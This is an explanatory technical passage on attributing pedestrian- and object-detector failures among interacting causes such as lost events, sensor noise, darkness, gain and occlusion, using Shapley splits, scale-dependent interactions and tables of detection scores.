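There are several ways to divide the 28.8 points. The Shapley method, which also underlies many rankings of influencing factors, averages each factor's effect over the possible orders in which the damage occurs. Losing events lowers the score by 12.8 points if it happens first and by 38.4 − 13.9 = 24.5 if the noise is already there, an average of 18.65. Noise lowers it by 4.3 points if it comes first and by 29.9 − 13.9 = 16.0 if the events are already gone, an average of 10.15. The two averages add up to 28.8.

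With two causes, this gives each one its separate loss plus half of the extra 11.7 points, which comes to 18.65 points for missing events and 10.15 for noise. The equal division is a convention. Dividing the whole 28.8-point loss in proportion to the separate losses would give 21.6 and 7.2 points instead. The four scores are measured, but no version of the experiment shows a loss of 18.65 points from missing events or 10.15 from noise, because those figures depend on the rule chosen for dividing the part that belongs to neither cause alone.

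An engineer who has to improve the damaged input can't use the Shapley value for noise, 10.15, to predict the gain from reducing noise. From 13.9, removing all the noise would gain 16.0 points and restoring all the events would gain 24.5. The simple noise filter that Feng and Zhou tried gained only 4.0.

The split also depends on how much noise there is. The researchers repeated the test with about three and ten times as much.

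| Added noise | Score, all events | Score, 30% of events | Extra loss from the combination | Shapley share of event loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38.4 | 13.9 | 11.7 points | 65% |
| Medium | 32.8 | 3.7 | 16.3 points | 54% |
| Heavy | 20.0 | 0.3 | 6.9 points | 38% |

The same 70% of events are missing in every row, but the share of the damage attributed to them falls from 65% to 38%. So a claim like "lost events cause two thirds of the damage" is true only at one noise level and under one rule for splitting it.

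Feng and Zhou conclude that event detection fails because of the signal-to-noise ratio rather than brightness itself. Their experiment supports this for artificial noise spread evenly over the image. Real noise has more structure because it comes from sources such as faulty pixels and flickering lamps. It is also unclear how much noise a real night adds, because isolated events that looked like noise were no denser in low light than in good light in their recordings.

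### An interaction can depend on the scale

Measured by ratios, the two kinds of damage interact far more strongly under heavy noise than under light noise, even though the extra loss in the table above shrinks from 16.3 to 6.9 points. The loss in points is limited under heavy noise because noise alone had already reduced the score to 20.0, and it can't fall below zero. Without added noise, losing 70% of the events left 70% of the score. The same proportional drop would have left 26.9 under light noise and 14.0 under heavy noise, but the actual scores were 13.9 and 0.3.

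In the stratification example, an interaction changed direction between percentage points and odds. Changing the scale can also make an interaction disappear, as these invented miss rates for two detectors show.

| | Light, visible | Dark, visible | Light, occluded | Dark, occluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 65% |
| Detector 2 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

For detector 1, darkness adds 15 percentage points to the miss rate whether or not the person is occluded, so there is no interaction in percentage points. But it multiplies the odds of a miss by 3 for visible people and by 1.9 for occluded ones, so there is an interaction in log-odds. For detector 2, darkness triples the odds in both groups, so there is no interaction in log-odds. But there is one in percentage points, because darkness adds 15 points for visible people and 25 for occluded ones.

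*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a formula for the interaction on each scale. For odds, the formula divides the odds ratio for both factors together by the product of their separate odds ratios, and a result of 1 means no interaction. Compared with a visible person in the light, darkness alone multiplies the odds of a miss by 3 and occlusion alone multiplies them by 9. Together they multiply the odds by 16.7 for detector 1 and by 27 for detector 2, so the formula gives 0.62 for detector 1 and 1 for detector 2.

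According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one scale, additive or multiplicative. Reporting that "darkness and occlusion do not interact" is therefore incomplete without specifying the scale.

Some interactions are large on any scale. In one daylight recording, Feng and Zhou's detector found 88% of objects with the full input, 64% after losing events, 87% with medium noise and 2% with both. The two separate drops add up to 25 percentage points, while the combined drop is 86. In log-odds, the figures are 1.5 and 5.9. This is only one recording, with 165 labelled frames.

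### What does "darkness" include?

The same problem arises within a single attribute. When fewer photons reach the camera, the image has more noise, more blur or less contrast, depending on the gain and exposure. "Darkness" covers all three, but they may not harm detection equally.

Pais and colleagues showed how much the gain matters by running a second version of the test described earlier. In the first version, they darkened images of 500 people and raised the gain to compensate. In the second, they darkened the images but left the gain unchanged. The light levels in the table are the average number of electrons per pixel that the sensor recorded inside the person's box.

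| Light level | Mean average precision, gain unchanged | Mean average precision, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 6,969 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 43 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

At the lowest level, the detector found nobody in one version and kept two thirds of its score in the other, although the same amount of light had reached the sensor. Raising the gain multiplies the signal before the camera rounds it to whole numbers, and keeps the image within the brightness range the detector learned from. Pais and colleagues consider it a weakness of the detector that such a simple multiplication affects it so much.

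A car's camera normally adjusts its gain, so the right-hand column is closer to an ordinary dark street. But the camera sets one gain for the whole image. If someone stands in deep shadow beside a bright shop window, the camera may keep the gain low, and that person's case could then be closer to the left-hand column. Two pedestrians who receive the same light could therefore have different chances of detection because of what is next to them.

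Pais and colleagues also darkened images of well-lit people to match real images of similarly sized people in low light. The score was 0.30 for the real dark images, 0.31 for darkened images with realistic noise and 0.33 for darkened images without it. When they left out both the noise and the gain adjustment, the score was 0.26. At those light levels, leaving out the gain adjustment changed the score more than leaving out the noise.

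Other attributes also cover several physical changes. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, point out that "blur" can come from an out-of-focus lens, movement during the exposure or software that smooths the image. Focus blur depends on distance and motion blur on speed, so a detector that handles one may fail on the other.

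They also warn against comparing attributes by the severity levels, usually 1 to 5, used in robustness tests. In one widely used set, level 3 of altered colour saturation changes the image less than level 2 on all three measures they calculated. If a detector loses more at level 3 of blur than at level 3 of darkness, the designers may simply have chosen a stronger blur. Their own scheme assigns each degradation to one dominant source, and they acknowledge that this simplifies mixed cases, which would include most night images.

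### Named attributes or physical variables?

Researchers could drop words like "darkness" and study only photons, noise, blur and contrast. These variables explain more, so an engineer can use them to decide whether to shorten the exposure, fit a larger sensor or aim the headlamps differently. An effect of noise measured with one camera is also more likely to hold for another than an effect of "night".

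But people have to observe and regulate the conditions in which a car drives, and they can do this with darkness. A driver can see that it is dark, test track staff can set the street lighting to 10 lux, and a regulator can require a test at that level. Nobody can enforce a rule against driving when the contrast between a pedestrian and the background is too low relative to the image noise, because the car would have to find the pedestrian before it could measure the contrast. Physical variables such as noise, blur and contrast are also correlated with one another, so replacing darkness with them gives the analyst three correlated attributes instead of one.

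Noise, blur and contrast mediate the effect of darkness on detection. The total effect of darkness, with the camera responding as it normally does, is the right basis for deciding whether the car may drive at night, and the effects of noise, blur and contrast are the right basis for deciding what to change in the car. The total effect is meaningful only if the analyst states what "dark" meant: the light on the pedestrian, the exposure and gain, and whether the headlamps were on.

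### What to report instead of one cause

For a single rendered miss, the analyst can list the changes that would have led to a detection. A report on someone like pedestrian C might read: "The detector missed this person at 1 lux with 60% of the body behind a van. It still missed them when only the light was raised to 20 lux or only the van was moved aside. With both changes, it found them in 19 of 20 renderings." This report includes the alternative light level and the effect of sensor noise, and the analyst doesn't have to choose between darkness and occlusion. Five yes-or-no attributes give only 32 combinations to render per person.

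For a group of pedestrians, the most useful figures are the effects of each attribute at stated values of the others. For example, if darkness adds 15 points to the miss rate for visible people and 25 for occluded ones, reporting both effects is more informative than reporting an average of 20, which might apply to nobody and would change if the share of occluded people changed. The report should also give the miss rate for each combination of attributes, so that readers can calculate the interaction on whichever scale they need. If someone asks for percentage shares of the blame, the analyst can add a Shapley split, provided the report states the rule and the conditions next to it.

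The last thing to report is the number of misses that remain after both attributes are changed. In the example with 100 missed pedestrians, 15 were still missed in the light and without the van. Dividing all 100 misses between darkness and occlusion would hide these 15. Some of these people may be too small or wear clothes that were rare in the training images. Others, like the woman with the luggage trolley, may count as missed only because of how an annotator drew the box. A team can look through 15 images by hand, and any pattern it finds could be the next attribute to change in the simulator.
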